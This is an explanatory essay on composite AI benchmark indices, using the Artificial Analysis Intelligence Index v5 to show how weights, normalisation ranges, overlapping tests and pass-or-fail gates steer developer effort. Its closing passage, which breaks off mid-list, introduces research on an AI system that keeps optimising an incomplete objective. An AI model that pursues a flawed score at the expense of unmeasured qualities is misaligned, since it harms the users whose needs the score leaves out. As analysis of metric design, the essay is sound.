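# Composite indices with fixed weights and how they redirect evaluation and development effort

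## What a composite index with fixed weights is

A composite index combines several measures into one score by a stated rule. The index publisher chooses the measures, converts them to a common scale and adds them together, giving some more weight than others. Examples include rankings of countries by ease of doing business, many benchmark suites for computer processors and some of the most widely quoted rankings of AI models.

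Publishers generally offer an index as a description of how things stand. But once the developers whose products it ranks start competing on the score, the weights also influence what they choose to improve. A developer who could raise either of two measures by the same amount with the same effort gains more by raising the one with the larger weight, and improving a quality that the publisher left out does nothing for the score.

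### The formula

For an index with fixed weights the rule is a weighted sum:

**S = Σ wᵢ · nᵢ(xᵢ)**

S is the score. Each xᵢ is the raw result on one component (a measure included in the index), such as the percentage of questions a model answers correctly. The function nᵢ normalises that result, putting it on a scale shared with the other components, commonly 0 to 100. The weight wᵢ, also called the nominal weight, is the share of the total that the publisher gives to the component. Σ means adding up the weighted, normalised results for all components. If the shared scale is 0 to 100 and the weights sum to 1, S also runs from 0 to 100.

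A current example is the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent company that benchmarks large language models (the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude). Version 5, announced on 27 October 2026, has four categories weighted at 25% each, divided among nine evaluations (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Version 5.0.1, in use that November, keeps the same weights.

| Category | Evaluation | What the model has to do | Weight |
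|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Produce files for 91 tasks in multi-week business projects | 15% |
| Knowledge Work | AutomationBench-AA | Carry out 657 workflows across simulated business apps | 5% |
| Knowledge Work | GDP.pdf | Complete 100 tasks based on long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Make 132 changes to open-source projects that a maintainer would accept | 15% |
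| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete 66 technical tasks at a command line | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Complete 70 scientific research tasks at a command line | 15% |
| Science | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Solve 40 research-level physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Answer 3,000 factual questions, or decline to | 10% accuracy, 5% non-hallucination |
| General | HLE-Diamond | Answer 1,000 expert questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge | 10% |

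The nine evaluations provide ten components because AA-Omniscience supplies two. Most of the raw results are already percentages, but AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, the kind used in chess. Artificial Analysis converts that rating to the common scale using a fixed range.

The publisher sets fixed weights in advance, uses the same ones for everyone, and doesn't change them until the next revision. Fitted weights are estimated from the results with a statistical model, so they can change whenever new results arrive.

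### A weight is an exchange rate

If a model loses one normalised point on component i, its score S drops by wᵢ, and it has to gain wᵢ/wⱼ points on component j to make up the loss. That ratio is the exchange rate between the two components. In v5.0.1, one point on FrontierCode 2.0 offsets three points on GDP.pdf, because their weights are 15% and 5%. The rate is the same at every level of performance, so going from 10% to 11% on a test adds as much to S as going from 90% to 91%, even if the two gains differ in difficulty or in value to a user.

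AA-Omniscience contributes to the index through two measures. Accuracy has a weight of 10%, and the non-hallucination rate, which is 1 minus the hallucination rate, has a weight of 5%. A hallucination is, roughly, a false answer that the model gives as fact. Other things equal, one point of accuracy offsets two points of hallucination rate. If a model's hallucination rate rises from 30% to 40%, it loses half an index point, which five more points of accuracy would restore.

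Other things are seldom equal here, because the same answers enter both figures. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page defines the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by all responses that were not correct:

**hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)**

The hallucination rate differs from the share of questions that a model gets wrong. A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and gets the other ten wrong has a hallucination rate of 100%. One that gets 20 right and 20 wrong and declines 60 has a rate of 25%, although it gives twice as many false answers. Because the denominator excludes correct answers, every gain in accuracy also changes the hallucination rate, and the direction depends on what the new correct answers replace. The table shows this for a model facing 100 questions, leaving partial answers aside.

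| Change | Correct / wrong / declined | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50 / 25 / 25 | 50% | 50% | 7.5 points |
| Ten declined questions become correct | 60 / 25 / 15 | 60% | 62.5% | 7.9 points |
| Ten wrong answers become declined | 50 / 15 / 35 | 50% | 30% | 8.5 points |
| Ten wrong answers become correct | 60 / 15 / 25 | 60% | 37.5% | 9.1 points |

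Teaching this model ten facts that it used to decline to give raises its score by less than half a point, because the 25 wrong answers become a larger share of the questions it doesn't answer correctly. Training it to decline ten questions that it used to get wrong raises the score by a full point. Someone reading only the nominal weights, 10% against 5%, would expect the first change to raise the score more.

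The same arithmetic determines how sure a model should be before it answers. From the starting point in the table, attempting one more question adds about 0.05 index points if the answer is right and subtracts 0.10 if it is wrong, so a guess raises the expected score only if its chance of being right is above two in three. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) makes the penalty for a wrong answer equal to the reward for a correct one in the benchmark's own main score, which puts the break-even point at one in two. With no penalty, any guess that might be right raises the expected score. Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that grading without a penalty gives models, and the laboratories training them, an incentive to attempt every question.

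Jackson and colleagues conceded that a model that declined every question would score zero on their headline measure, enough for fourth place among the 36 models they tested. They thought this case was rare in practice, since the lowest attempt rate they saw was 42%. Under the v5.0.1 weights, this model would get all five points for non-hallucination. GPT-5 at its high setting, with the 39% accuracy and 81% hallucination rate they measured on the original question set, would get 4.85 points for accuracy and non-hallucination combined.

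### What the sum hides and what it leaves out

In a weighted sum, a point on one component is worth the same however the model did on the others, so a high score on one component can make up for a low score on another. If the publisher multiplied the components instead, a zero on one would make the whole score zero. At the launch of version 5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 57, both at their maximum effort setting. Astra led by four points on Terminal-Bench-Science (63% to 59%), and Opus led by four on FrontierCode (46% to 42%). Each test has a weight of 15%, so the two leads cancel out in the total.

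The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka lists index scores in his online gallery of model architectures, and his data of 2 November 2026 include a more lopsided example. Mistral Large 4 scores 26.0 overall, with 40.6 in Knowledge Work, 31.7 in General, 18.9 in Coding and 13.0 in Science. A model with 26 in every category would have the same total but suit quite different buyers. Raschka warns that his category figures may not average exactly to the official score, partly because Artificial Analysis freezes the AA-Briefcase rating it uses, but here the difference is within a tenth of a point.

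Some components do contain a gate, a condition that sets a score to zero when the model fails it. A task in AutomationBench-AA scores zero if the model breaks a guardrail, a requirement that was met at the start and had to stay met. An attempt in FrontierCode 2.0 scores zero if it fails any check that would block the change. But these gates apply only to single tasks, and the index then adds up the results as usual. A model that broke a guardrail in all 657 AutomationBench-AA tasks would lose 5% of the index and could, in principle, still score 95.

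Anything outside the index has a weight of zero. v5.0.1 leaves out a good deal because its suite consists mainly of English text. Artificial Analysis benchmarks visual reasoning, speech input and multilingual performance separately, although models that accept images receive them in GDP.pdf and in 272 of the HLE-Diamond questions. A model could double its result on the company's Multilingual Index, which spans sixteen languages including Hindi, Swahili and Burmese, without changing its Intelligence Index score. The company's standalone tests of legal work, health conversations and exact instruction-following also have no weight in the index. *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price* charts price, output speed and latency (the delay before a response) separately.

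Cost is probably the first omission buyers notice. Opus 5.5 scores 35 at its low effort setting, where it does less computation per task, and 58 at the maximum. Its average cost per task rises from $0.98 to $10.04, but the score doesn't account for this tenfold increase. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol comes within four points of Opus for $1.27 a task, but the ranking doesn't show the difference in cost.

A quality that the index omits may still improve along with the score if whatever makes models better at the components also makes them better at the omitted quality, but this is not guaranteed. In 2025 the Intelligence Index combined ten evaluations, which did not yet include AA-Omniscience. Jackson and colleagues compared the two and found that MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b had strong index scores but poor AA-Omniscience results because they hallucinated so often, while the older Llama 3.1 405B did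 well on AA-Omniscience despite ranking lower overall. These are a few selected cases, but they show that a high index score did not guarantee factual reliability when reliability had no weight in the index.

### Who uses the score, and the case for a single number

The technology news site VentureBeat describes developers and enterprise buyers as close followers of the company's rankings. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* describes the index as the scorecard that Anthropic and Google both cite, and reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with a score of 65. Journalists can make a headline out of one number but not out of nine. Commentators use the index to compare models that have little else in common. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, was astonished in August that Qwen 3.8 27B, with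 27 billion parameters, scored one point below a DeepSeek model with 1.7 trillion. An investor can use the same figure to judge which laboratory is ahead.

There is a good argument for a single score with published weights. When version 5 came out, six models each led at least one of the nine evaluations, so ranking the models overall requires deciding how much each evaluation matters. A buyer who compares the results and picks a model also makes that decision, privately and perhaps without noticing. When a publisher sets and prints the weights, the same weights apply to every model, and readers who disagree can recalculate the score with their own.

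An agreed total also makes it harder for companies to quote results selectively. Five companies could each have truthfully advertised a first place on that launch day, but only one could claim the top of the index.

An index that combines nine tests is also less noisy than most of those tests. CritPt's hard subset, for example, has 40 problems. If we treat them as a sample of all the physics problems that could have been set, the score of a model that solves about 60% of them has a standard error of up to eight percentage points, which is large compared with the gaps between leading models. At a weight of 10%, that error moves the index by less than one point, and errors on different tests partly cancel.

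How useful the total score is to a particular user depends on how closely the weights match that user's needs. Artificial Analysis is confident that its index is a more useful synthesis than any other existing metric, but acknowledges on the same page that it may not apply directly to every use case. Raschka treats the index as a broad check on a new release and adds that a difference in score cannot identify which design choice caused it. Jackson and colleagues, who work at Artificial Analysis, advise choosing a model by the demands of the task wherever knowledge is important. The total is a sensible starting point for a company that wants one general-purpose model and doesn't yet know how its staff will use it, but a translation agency would be relying on a score that gives translation no weight.

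Some users will not look at the components, because software will read the score for them. According to HeadTopics' *Artificial AnalysisがAIモデル選定と一元管理システムTokedexを公開*, a Japanese news summary, Artificial Analysis has released Tokedex, a tool that sends requests to models by rules such as "the cheapest model with an Intelligence Index score of 50 or more". Under that rule, a model with 49 points receives no requests but may receive all of them if it gains one point. Other things equal, it could gain that point by raising its accuracy on AA-Omniscience by ten points or by lowering its hallucination rate by twenty points.

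## Choosing the components and putting them on one scale

The exchange rates in v5.0.1 depend on more than the weights. Before setting weights, a publisher decides which tests to include, how to convert their results to a common scale and how to combine them. Each decision can make a component count for more or less than its nominal weight suggests.

### Overlapping tests count twice

Suppose two tests always give a model the same normalised result, n. With weights w₁ and w₂, they add w₁n + w₂n = (w₁ + w₂)n to the score, the same as one test with the combined weight. Real tests never overlap perfectly, but some come close.

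In the preprint *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) measured how much the tests overlap in the second version of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. The leaderboard combined six tests: IFEval (following exact instructions), BBH (assorted reasoning problems), MATH (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science), MuSR (reasoning about long stories) and MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects). Across 4,576 models, BBH and MMLU-Pro produced almost the same ranking. Their Spearman correlation, which compares ranks and has a maximum of 1, was 0.96, and it stayed between 0.88 and 0.97 in all seven subgroups they checked. At equal weights, each test makes up a sixth of the total, so whatever BBH and MMLU-Pro both measure makes up about a third.

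To summarise the overlap among all six tests, Sha and Zhao use a statistic they call effective dimensionality. It splits the differences between models into independent axes and takes p, the share of the variance that lies along each:

**ED = 1 / Σ p²**

ED ranges from 1, when all the variance lies along one axis, to 6, when it is spread evenly over six. On the leaderboard, the first axis had 75.6% of the variance and ED was 1.66, so the six scores held about as much independent information as two unrelated ones. Removing MMLU-Pro changed ED by less than 0.02, while removing IFEval, which had the weakest correlations with the other tests, changed it by 0.30.

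Sha and Zhao also recalculated the ranking without MMLU-Pro, which cut the weight on whatever the pair share from about a third to a fifth. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of models and −1 when they disagree on every pair, was 0.946, so about 97% of pairs kept their order. Nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten, but the leader dropped to fourth, a variant of Qwen2.5-72B took first place, and 1,477 models moved by more than 100 places. The change would hardly be noticeable to someone using the list to find a good model, but it would matter to a company advertising its first place.

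Removing more tests changed the ranking more. When Sha and Zhao kept only IFEval, MATH and MuSR, chosen because they overlap least, τ fell to 0.837 and half of the top ten dropped out. Across all possible sets of four tests, τ ranged from 0.764 to 0.943.

They conclude that the choice of tests affects the ranking more than the choice of weights, but their evidence for this is weak. They measured the effect of selection by how much the whole ranking changed, and the effect of weighting by how often random weights produced a new leader, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Selection is also an extreme form of weighting, because dropping a test sets its weight to zero and scales up the rest. Their figures do show that including or dropping a test can rearrange a ranking even if the publisher weights all the remaining tests equally.

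The set of four whose ranking came closest to the full ranking was IFEval, BBH, MATH and MMLU-Pro, which includes both near-duplicates. This is unsurprising because the full ranking already gave double weight to what the two have in common. A publisher who prunes an index by checking that the ranking stays the same will tend to preserve any double weights in the original.

How much two tests overlap also depends on the models. MATH and MuSR correlated at about 0.5 across all 4,576 models but at −0.64 in a group of 188 better-known ones. ED was 1.40 among the upper-middle models on the leaderboard and 2.52 among the strongest, whose strengths were more varied. A publisher who ranks only leading models should therefore measure overlap on leading models. Sha and Zhao add that two tests can correlate because current models happen to be good or bad at both, even if the tests measure distinct abilities.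 In that case, a developer who trained for just one of the tests could weaken the correlation.

Category names don't reliably show how much components overlap. MMLU-Pro's subjects range from biology to economics, yet the rankings in any two subjects had an average correlation of 0.95. Tasks can also overlap because they have the same format. Sha and Zhao think this is why results correlate across tasks in SWE-bench, a test of fixing reported bugs in real software. Every SWE-bench task involves reading the report, finding the code, editing it and testing the change.

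In v5.0.1, Terminal-Bench 4.0 makes up 10% of the index, under Coding, and Terminal-Bench-Science makes up 15%, under Science. Artificial Analysis runs both with the same agent software, mini-swe-agent, and in both a model passes a task only if it passes every check. If general skill at the command line explains most of the differences between models on both tests, that skill has a weight of nearly 25%, about as much as a whole category. Artificial Analysis could check this by correlating the two sets of scores. Sha and Zhao suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a new component should have a correlation below 0.7 with every test already in the suite, and they flag any pair above 0.9 as a candidate for pruning.

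### Keeping a near-duplicate at a lower weight

Dropping one of two overlapping tests has a cost, because two separate measurements of an ability are less noisy than one. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, propose keeping both and reducing their weights. Their method uses a language model to turn each benchmark's written description into a vector, and the angle between two vectors gives a distance d. A function k converts the distance to a similarity, which is 1 for identical descriptions and falls towards 0 as they diverge. The weight of benchmark i is the inverse of its total similarity to every benchmark in the pool, including itself:

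**vᵢ ∝ 1 / Σⱼ k(dᵢⱼ)**

A benchmark with no close neighbours has a total similarity of 1 and gets a full unit of weight. Five identical copies each have a total of 5, so each gets a fifth of a unit and together they get one. Two benchmarks with a similarity of 0.5 each have a total of 1.5 and get two thirds of a unit, so adding the second raises their combined weight from one unit to one and a third.

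Lin and Lin tested the method on 5,371 scores that developers had reported for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks. They added four copies of one benchmark, recalculated the ranking, and repeated this for eight different benchmarks. When they averaged standardised scores, the copies moved models by an average of 5.9 places. When they fitted a curve to each benchmark to put all the results on one ability scale, but still weighted the benchmarks equally, the average move fell to 1.95 places. With the similarity weights, the average was 0.63 places, although the largest single move was still 44.

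Missing results caused a problem for the similarity weights. Developers report only some scores, and about 90% of the cells in Lin and Lin's table were empty. When the copies had results for only a quarter of the models that had the original, the similarity weights moved models by 0.76 places, slightly worse than 0.68 with equal weights. A model with a result for the original but none for its four copies got only a fifth of a unit of weight for that test, while a model with all five results got a full unit.

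Lin and Lin solved this by calculating the weights separately for each model, using only the benchmarks for which it had results, and the average move fell to 0.15 places. But the weights then differ between models, so the index no longer has fixed weights. If the publisher runs every test on every model, both versions of the method give the same weights and the problem doesn't arise.

The similarity weights didn't make the ranking significantly better at predicting results on benchmarks left out of the calculation, so the main reason to use them is to protect against duplicates. They may still miss some, because the method compares descriptions and Lin and Lin set it to pick out near-identical listings. A pair like BBH and MMLU-Pro, one described as reasoning and the other as academic knowledge, might keep most of its double weight. A publisher would also need to check the correlation between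 scores.

### How the range changes the weight

Percentages come with an obvious range, from 0 to 100. An Elo rating has no natural top or bottom, so the publisher has to choose them. AA-Briefcase combines pairwise comparisons of models' work with pass rates on a checklist into one Elo rating, on a scale that gives GPT-5.5 at medium effort a rating of 1,000. Artificial Analysis then converts the rating with this rule:

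**n = clamp((Elo − 500) / 2000)**

The clamp sets results below 0 to 0 and results above 1 to 1. A rating of 500 becomes 0%, 2,500 becomes 100%, and GPT-5.5's 1,000 becomes 25%.

A gain of 100 Elo raises the normalised result by five percentage points. At a weight of 15%, this adds 0.75 points to the index. If the range were 1,000 instead of 2,000, the same gain would raise the normalised result by ten percentage points and add 1.5 points to the index. The table would still show a weight of 15%. In general, with a lower end L and an upper end U, one raw unit of component i adds this many points to an index that runs from 0 to 100:

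**100 · wᵢ / (U − L)**

Halving the Elo range has the same effect on the differences between models as doubling the weight, as long as the models stay inside the range. Under the current rule, 100 Elo offsets five points on FrontierCode 2.0. With a range of 1,000, it would offset ten. Elo changes outside the range have no effect, so a model gains nothing by improving from 300 to 450 or by rising further once it is above 2,500.

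Artificial Analysis reserves the right to update the range as models improve, so that the component keeps separating them. Narrowing the range would give AA-Briefcase more influence on the index without changing its listed weight. A change in how the company calculates Elo ratings can have the same effect. Version 1.1 of AA-Briefcase fits the ratings with a different statistical model, and the company says the ratings shifted but their order largely held. If a new fit spreads the same models 10% further apart, each gap between them counts for 10% more in the index.

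Some publishers choose meaningful endpoints for each component's range. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025), which proposes an index of how independently AI systems can work, typically sets the lower end at the performance of a strong existing system and the upper end at that of an expert team. A normalised score of 50% is then halfway between the two, which is easier to interpret than halfway between two round Elo numbers. But a high lower end narrows the range. If a percentage test ran from 40 to 90, each raw point inside the range would count as two normalised points, and a model that improved from 10% to 39% would get no credit.

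A publisher can avoid choosing endpoints for each scale by subtracting the average of all the models' results on a test from each result and dividing by the standard deviation. This gives every component the same spread, so a test with closely bunched results counts as much as one with widely scattered results. But the standard deviation depends on which models are on the list. Adding a few very weak models would increase it more on some tests than on others, which would change how much a point on one test is worth relative to a point on another.

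### Adding or multiplying

The main alternative to a weighted sum, or arithmetic mean, is the geometric mean, which multiplies the normalised results, each raised to the power of its weight:

**G = Π nᵢ^wᵢ**

With two equally weighted components, this is the square root of their product. The table compares the two rules.

| Results on the two components | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
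| 50 and 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 90 and 10 | 50 | 30 |
| 91 and 10 | 50.5 | 30.2 |
| 90 and 11 | 50.5 | 31.5 |

The arithmetic mean gives the balanced and lopsided models the same score, while the geometric mean puts the balanced model 20 points ahead. The last two rows show the effect on the exchange rate. For a model at 90 and 10, a point on either component raises the arithmetic mean by the same amount, but a point on the weaker component raises the geometric mean about nine times as much as a point on the stronger one. Although the nominal weights are equal in both cases, the exchange rate under the geometric mean depends on the ratio between the model's results.

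Changing the rule of combination also changes which part of normalisation affects the ranking. Under the arithmetic mean, moving both ends of a range up by the same amount takes the same number of points from every model inside the range, so the order stays the same. Under the geometric mean, it can reverse the order. Suppose one model scores 50 and 50 on two components and another scores 90 and 30. The second leads by 52 to 50. If the publisher raises both ends of the second component's range so that each model loses 20 points on it, the scores become 50 and 30 against 90 and 10, and the first model leads by 39 to 30. Narrowing a range can change the order under the arithmetic mean. Under the geometric mean it can't, provided the lower end stays where it is and no model reaches the clamp, because it multiplies every model's result by the same factor. A publisher who switches to geometric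 means therefore has more reason to justify where each range starts and less reason to worry about its width.

Geometric means also magnify noise in results near zero. On a test of 40 problems, a model that solves one scores 2.5% and a model that solves two scores 5%. If both score 90% on an equally weighted second component, their geometric means are 15 and about 21, so one lucky answer raises the geometric mean by about six points, while it would raise the arithmetic mean by only 1.25.

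Chojecki uses a weighted geometric mean over ten qualities, including planning, memory and control of a physical body, because he wants to penalise lopsided systems. A plain geometric mean of these ten would be zero for any model that scored zero on physical control, whatever its other scores. That may be reasonable in an index of general autonomy, but it would make the index useless for comparing chatbots. Which mean is better depends on whether users can work around a model's weaknesses. A company that can use one model for coding and another for writing loses little if each is lopsided, so the arithmetic mean suits it well enough. If one model has to do a whole job that needs both skills, the geometric mean is closer to how the work will turn out.

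### Gates

Gates, such as the guardrails in AutomationBench-AA, are stricter than either mean. A model that breaks a guardrail in a task scores zero on that task. Otherwise, its score is the percentage of the task's objectives it completed. A model that completes nine out of ten objectives but breaks a guardrail therefore scores below the 10% it would get for completing one objective and breaking no guardrails.

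FrontierCode uses gates because passing tests had proved a weak sign that code was acceptable. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), from a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports that the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. METR cautions that, unlike human developers, the AI systems had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

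Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, built FrontierCode with maintainers. In the first version, described in *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), maintainers divided their criteria into blockers, which a change had to meet before they would accept it, and non-blockers, such as readability. As in version 2.0, a change that passes every blocker gets the weighted total of the criteria it meets. If correctness were only a weighted criterion, worth 60% of the total, a tidy, readable change that didn't work could still score 40%.

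A gate is better than a weight when no amount of other quality would make the result usable. Artificial Analysis treats hallucination both ways. In AA-Omniscience, where one false answer doesn't spoil the others, the non-hallucination rate has a weight. In Harvey LAB-AA, the company's test of legal work, a single material hallucination sets the score for the whole task to zero, since a lawyer can't file a document that cites an invented precedent. A gate also needs a check that rarely makes mistakes. AutomationBench-AA suits a gate because a program, rather than an AI judge, inspects the final state of the simulated apps.

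FrontierCode's checks require more judgement. Lu and colleagues describe a task that asks for a new function to print warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line of a long warning and the older method for the remaining lines. The output was the same as using the new function throughout, but the attempt failed a blocker and scored zero, the same as one that didn't work at all. The reviewers had a reason to object, since the code would break if someone later changed where the new function sends its messages. But if the check had been weighted instead, the maintainers could have deducted a few points.

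The risk of a wrong zero grows with the number of checks. If an attempt faces ten blockers and each one independently fails good work 2% of the time, about 18% of good attempts will score zero. To reduce these errors, Cognition had each task's author write a valid solution that differed from the expected one, and loosened the criteria if it failed. Task authors also tried to pass with deliberately bad solutions. For some tasks, a language model adapts the tests to harmless differences such as the name of a function. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a page from a research group that tracks AI benchmarks, notes that Cognition also reports a plain pass rate, which separates the effect of the gate from the quality of the work that passes it.

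Gates also discard partial credit. GDP.pdf has 1,275 criteria for 100 tasks, about 13 per task, and the index uses the share of attempts that meet every criterion for their task. Suppose, for simplicity, that a model has the same chance of meeting each criterion and that the criteria are independent. Raising that chance from 90% to 95% would double the share of perfect attempts, from about 25% to 51%, and add 1.3 points to the index. Raising it from 50% to 55% would leave the share below 0.1% and add almost nothing. If the index instead used the average share of criteria met, which Artificial Analysis also publishes, either improvement would add 0.25 points. The all-or-nothing rule therefore makes improving on GDP.pdf about five times as important to a developer whose model already meets 90% of the criteria, and almost irrelevant to one whose model meets half.

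How much a gate inside one component can lower the whole index depends on the component's weight and its number of tasks and attempts. AutomationBench-AA has 657 tasks and a weight of 5%, so breaking a guardrail in one task lowers a model's index score by at most 0.008 points. FrontierCode 2.0 has 132 tasks with three attempts each and a weight of 15%, so a failed blocker in one attempt lowers the score by up to 0.038 points, about five times as much. If the publisher thinks that deleting a customer's records is worse than an untidy code change, the gates alone won't make the index reflect that. The publisher would have to change the weights of the two components or apply a gate to the total score.

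## Predicting where developers will put their effort

Once a publisher releases its index's weights, developers can work out which improvements would raise their scores most per dollar spent. The publisher can do the same calculation before the release, using tools that economists developed while studying employers who pay by results but can measure only part of the work.

### Measured and unmeasured work

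*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a debate over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to drill the basic skills on the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and speaking and writing well. Either prediction can be right in the paper's model.

A teacher in the model divides effort between basic skills, t₁, and higher-order thinking, t₂, at a personal cost C(t₁, t₂). The school pays for measured progress in basic skills but can't measure progress in higher-order thinking. The teacher adds effort to basic skills until the last unit costs as much as it earns. How this affects effort on higher-order thinking depends on C₁₂, the amount by which extra effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other.

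If C₁₂ is positive, the tasks are substitutes. Higher pay for basic skills leads the teacher to spend more hours on them, which makes the remaining hours harder to spare, so higher-order thinking gets less effort. If C₁₂ is negative, the tasks are complements, and paying for one increases effort on both. If C₁₂ is zero, the pay doesn't affect effort on the unpaid task.

Teachers can only cut back on unpaid work if they already do some. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that they do, because people enjoy working up to a point. An AI developer has a commercial reason to work on qualities outside an index, since customers may pay for them.

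Much of the article deals with an extreme case in which the burden on the worker depends only on total effort, so every task competes fully with every other. Holmstrom and Milgrom use it to explain why homeowners rarely pay builders a bonus for finishing on time. If the job is worthless without care and attention, which the homeowner can't measure, any bonus for speed, however small, would lead the builder to put all their effort into speed. The best contract is therefore a fixed wage, under which the builder is willing to divide their effort as the homeowner asks.

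An index publisher cannot do the equivalent of paying a fixed wage. Even if it withheld the index, customers, investors and other rankings would still reward developers for some qualities more than others. The example of the builder's bonus still shows that a small reward can move a lot of effort if the effort shifts easily between tasks.

### From weights to gains

Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, adapt the multitask model to AI benchmarks. Their components are single test questions, but the algebra is the same for whole tests. It uses lists of numbers (vectors) and tables of numbers (matrices):

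| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| y | The results, one for each component |
| v | The weights, one for each component |
| a | The amounts of effort, one for each activity, such as pretraining (the initial training on a large body of text) or fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) |
| A | The effect of effort: entry Aᵢₖ is the number of points that one unit of activity k adds to component i |
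| ε | Random noise in the results, zero on average |
| C | The cost of effort: how quickly each activity becomes expensive, and whether it makes the others dearer or cheaper |

The results and the cost of producing them are:

**y = Aa + ε**

**cost = ½ a′Ca**

The mark ′ turns a column of numbers into a row, or swaps the rows and columns of a matrix, so that the multiplication works. With a single activity, the cost is ½Ca², so doubling the effort quadruples the cost, and each extra unit of effort adds more to the cost than the last.

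The score, v′y, is the sum of the results, each multiplied by its weight. The developer chooses the effort that maximises the expected score minus the cost of that effort. The score and the cost are in the same unit, so v also reflects how much an index point is worth to the developer.

One more unit of an activity raises the score by the sum of the points it adds to each component times that component's weight. A′v lists these values for all activities. Under v5.0.1, Terminal-Bench 4.0 has a weight of 10% and Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, so a unit of training that raises both by one point adds 0.25 points to the index. A unit that raises only FrontierCode 2.0 by one point adds 0.15.

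The cost of one more unit of each activity is Ca. The developer stops where the extra cost equals the extra score, so Ca = A′v. Solving for the effort gives:

**a\* = C⁻¹A′v**

C⁻¹ is the inverse of C, the matrix equivalent of dividing by it. Multiplying the chosen effort by A gives the expected gains:

**gains = Aa\* = AC⁻¹A′v = Mv, where M = AC⁻¹A′**

Each diagonal entry of the improvability matrix M is the number of points a component gains per unit of its own weight. The off-diagonal entries measure side effects. For example, M₂₁ is the number of points component 2 gains per unit of weight on component 1. Activities that raise both components make M₂₁ larger.

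The developer in Haupt and colleagues' model also dislikes risk, so noise in the score makes the developer worse off. The amount of noise doesn't depend on effort, so it doesn't change the developer's choice once the weights are set, but it does matter when the publisher chooses the weights.

Take an index of two components with equal weights, where the first is four times as improvable as the second and work on one has no effect on the other:

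**v = (0.5, 0.5), M = [[4, 0], [0, 1]]**

The gains are 4 × 0.5 = 2 points on the first component and 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 points on the second. The total effort, ½v′Mv, is 0.625, of which the developer puts 0.5 into the first component and 0.125 into the second. With equal weights, the developer therefore puts four times as much effort into the component that is easier to improve, and that component gains four times as much. To get equal gains, the publisher would need weights of 0.2 and 0.8. Each component would then gain 0.8 points, for a total of 1.6 points instead of 2.5.

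If an index point becomes twice as valuable to the developer, every gain doubles and the proportions stay the same. Improvability is less stable. Haupt and colleagues show that M depends on how much effort the developer is already making when costs and returns follow curves other than the simple ones above. The formula then predicts the effect of a small change in the weights, and the publisher has to estimate M again as models improve. If the best model already scores 97% on a test, more work can add at most three points.

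### Neglect and decline

An omitted quality has a weight of zero, but it still has a row in M because work on the components can affect it. The table shows three possibilities for an index with one component and one omitted quality. Both have an improvability of 2, and the component has a weight of 1.

| Side effect (M₂₁) | Developer's situation | Gain on the component | Gain on the omitted quality |
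|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The same work improves both | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | Each needs separate work | 2 | 0 |
| −1 | They compete for resources, or work on one damages the other | 2 | −1 |

In the middle row, the developer neglects the omitted quality but doesn't make it worse. That quality declines only in the last row, where M = [[2, −1], [−1, 2]]. The index rises by two points in all three cases, so a reader can't tell from the score alone which case occurred. In this model, the developer's response to the weights can't lower the score, because the resulting gain, v′Mv, is never negative.

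The same M can come from competition or from damage. With competition, each activity improves only one quality, but both need the same researchers and computing time, so doing more of one makes the other harder to do, and C₁₂ is positive. The developer does two more units of the measured work and one less unit of the other.

Work that raises a component of the index can damage a quality the index omits. For example, a developer might have three activities that take equal effort. The first raises the component by one point and lowers the omitted quality by one point, the second raises only the component, also by one point, and the third raises only the omitted quality. The developer does one unit of each of the first two and none of the third, so the component gains two points and the omitted quality loses one.

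The difference matters when the developer's budget grows, because extra researchers and computing time ease competition between the two qualities but don't stop a training method from damaging one of them. A publisher can prevent the decline in either case by giving the omitted quality enough weight, which here means at least half the weight of the existing component. With weights of 2/3 and 1/3, the existing component gains one point and the omitted quality doesn't change.

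The gains are changes from what the developer would have achieved without the index, so a negative gain may not appear as a drop from the old model to the new one. Suppose that customers reward both qualities equally, giving each a weight of 1. With M as in the last row of the table, both then improve by one point. If an index adds another unit of weight to the first quality, the gains become three and zero. The second quality has lost the one-point improvement it would have made, but someone comparing the old and new models would see only that it hadn't changed and could easily miss the effect of the index.

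### Optimising an incomplete score

In Haupt and colleagues' model, rising costs eventually stop the developer. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study an AI system that doesn't stop optimising the incomplete objective its designer gave it. The mathematics also applies to a company that pursues an incomplete score.

The designer cares about L attributes of the world, and the objective includes only J of them, with J less than L. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that:

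- more of any attribute is better for the designer;
- raising any attribute uses up some of a limited capacity;
- each attribute has a minimum;
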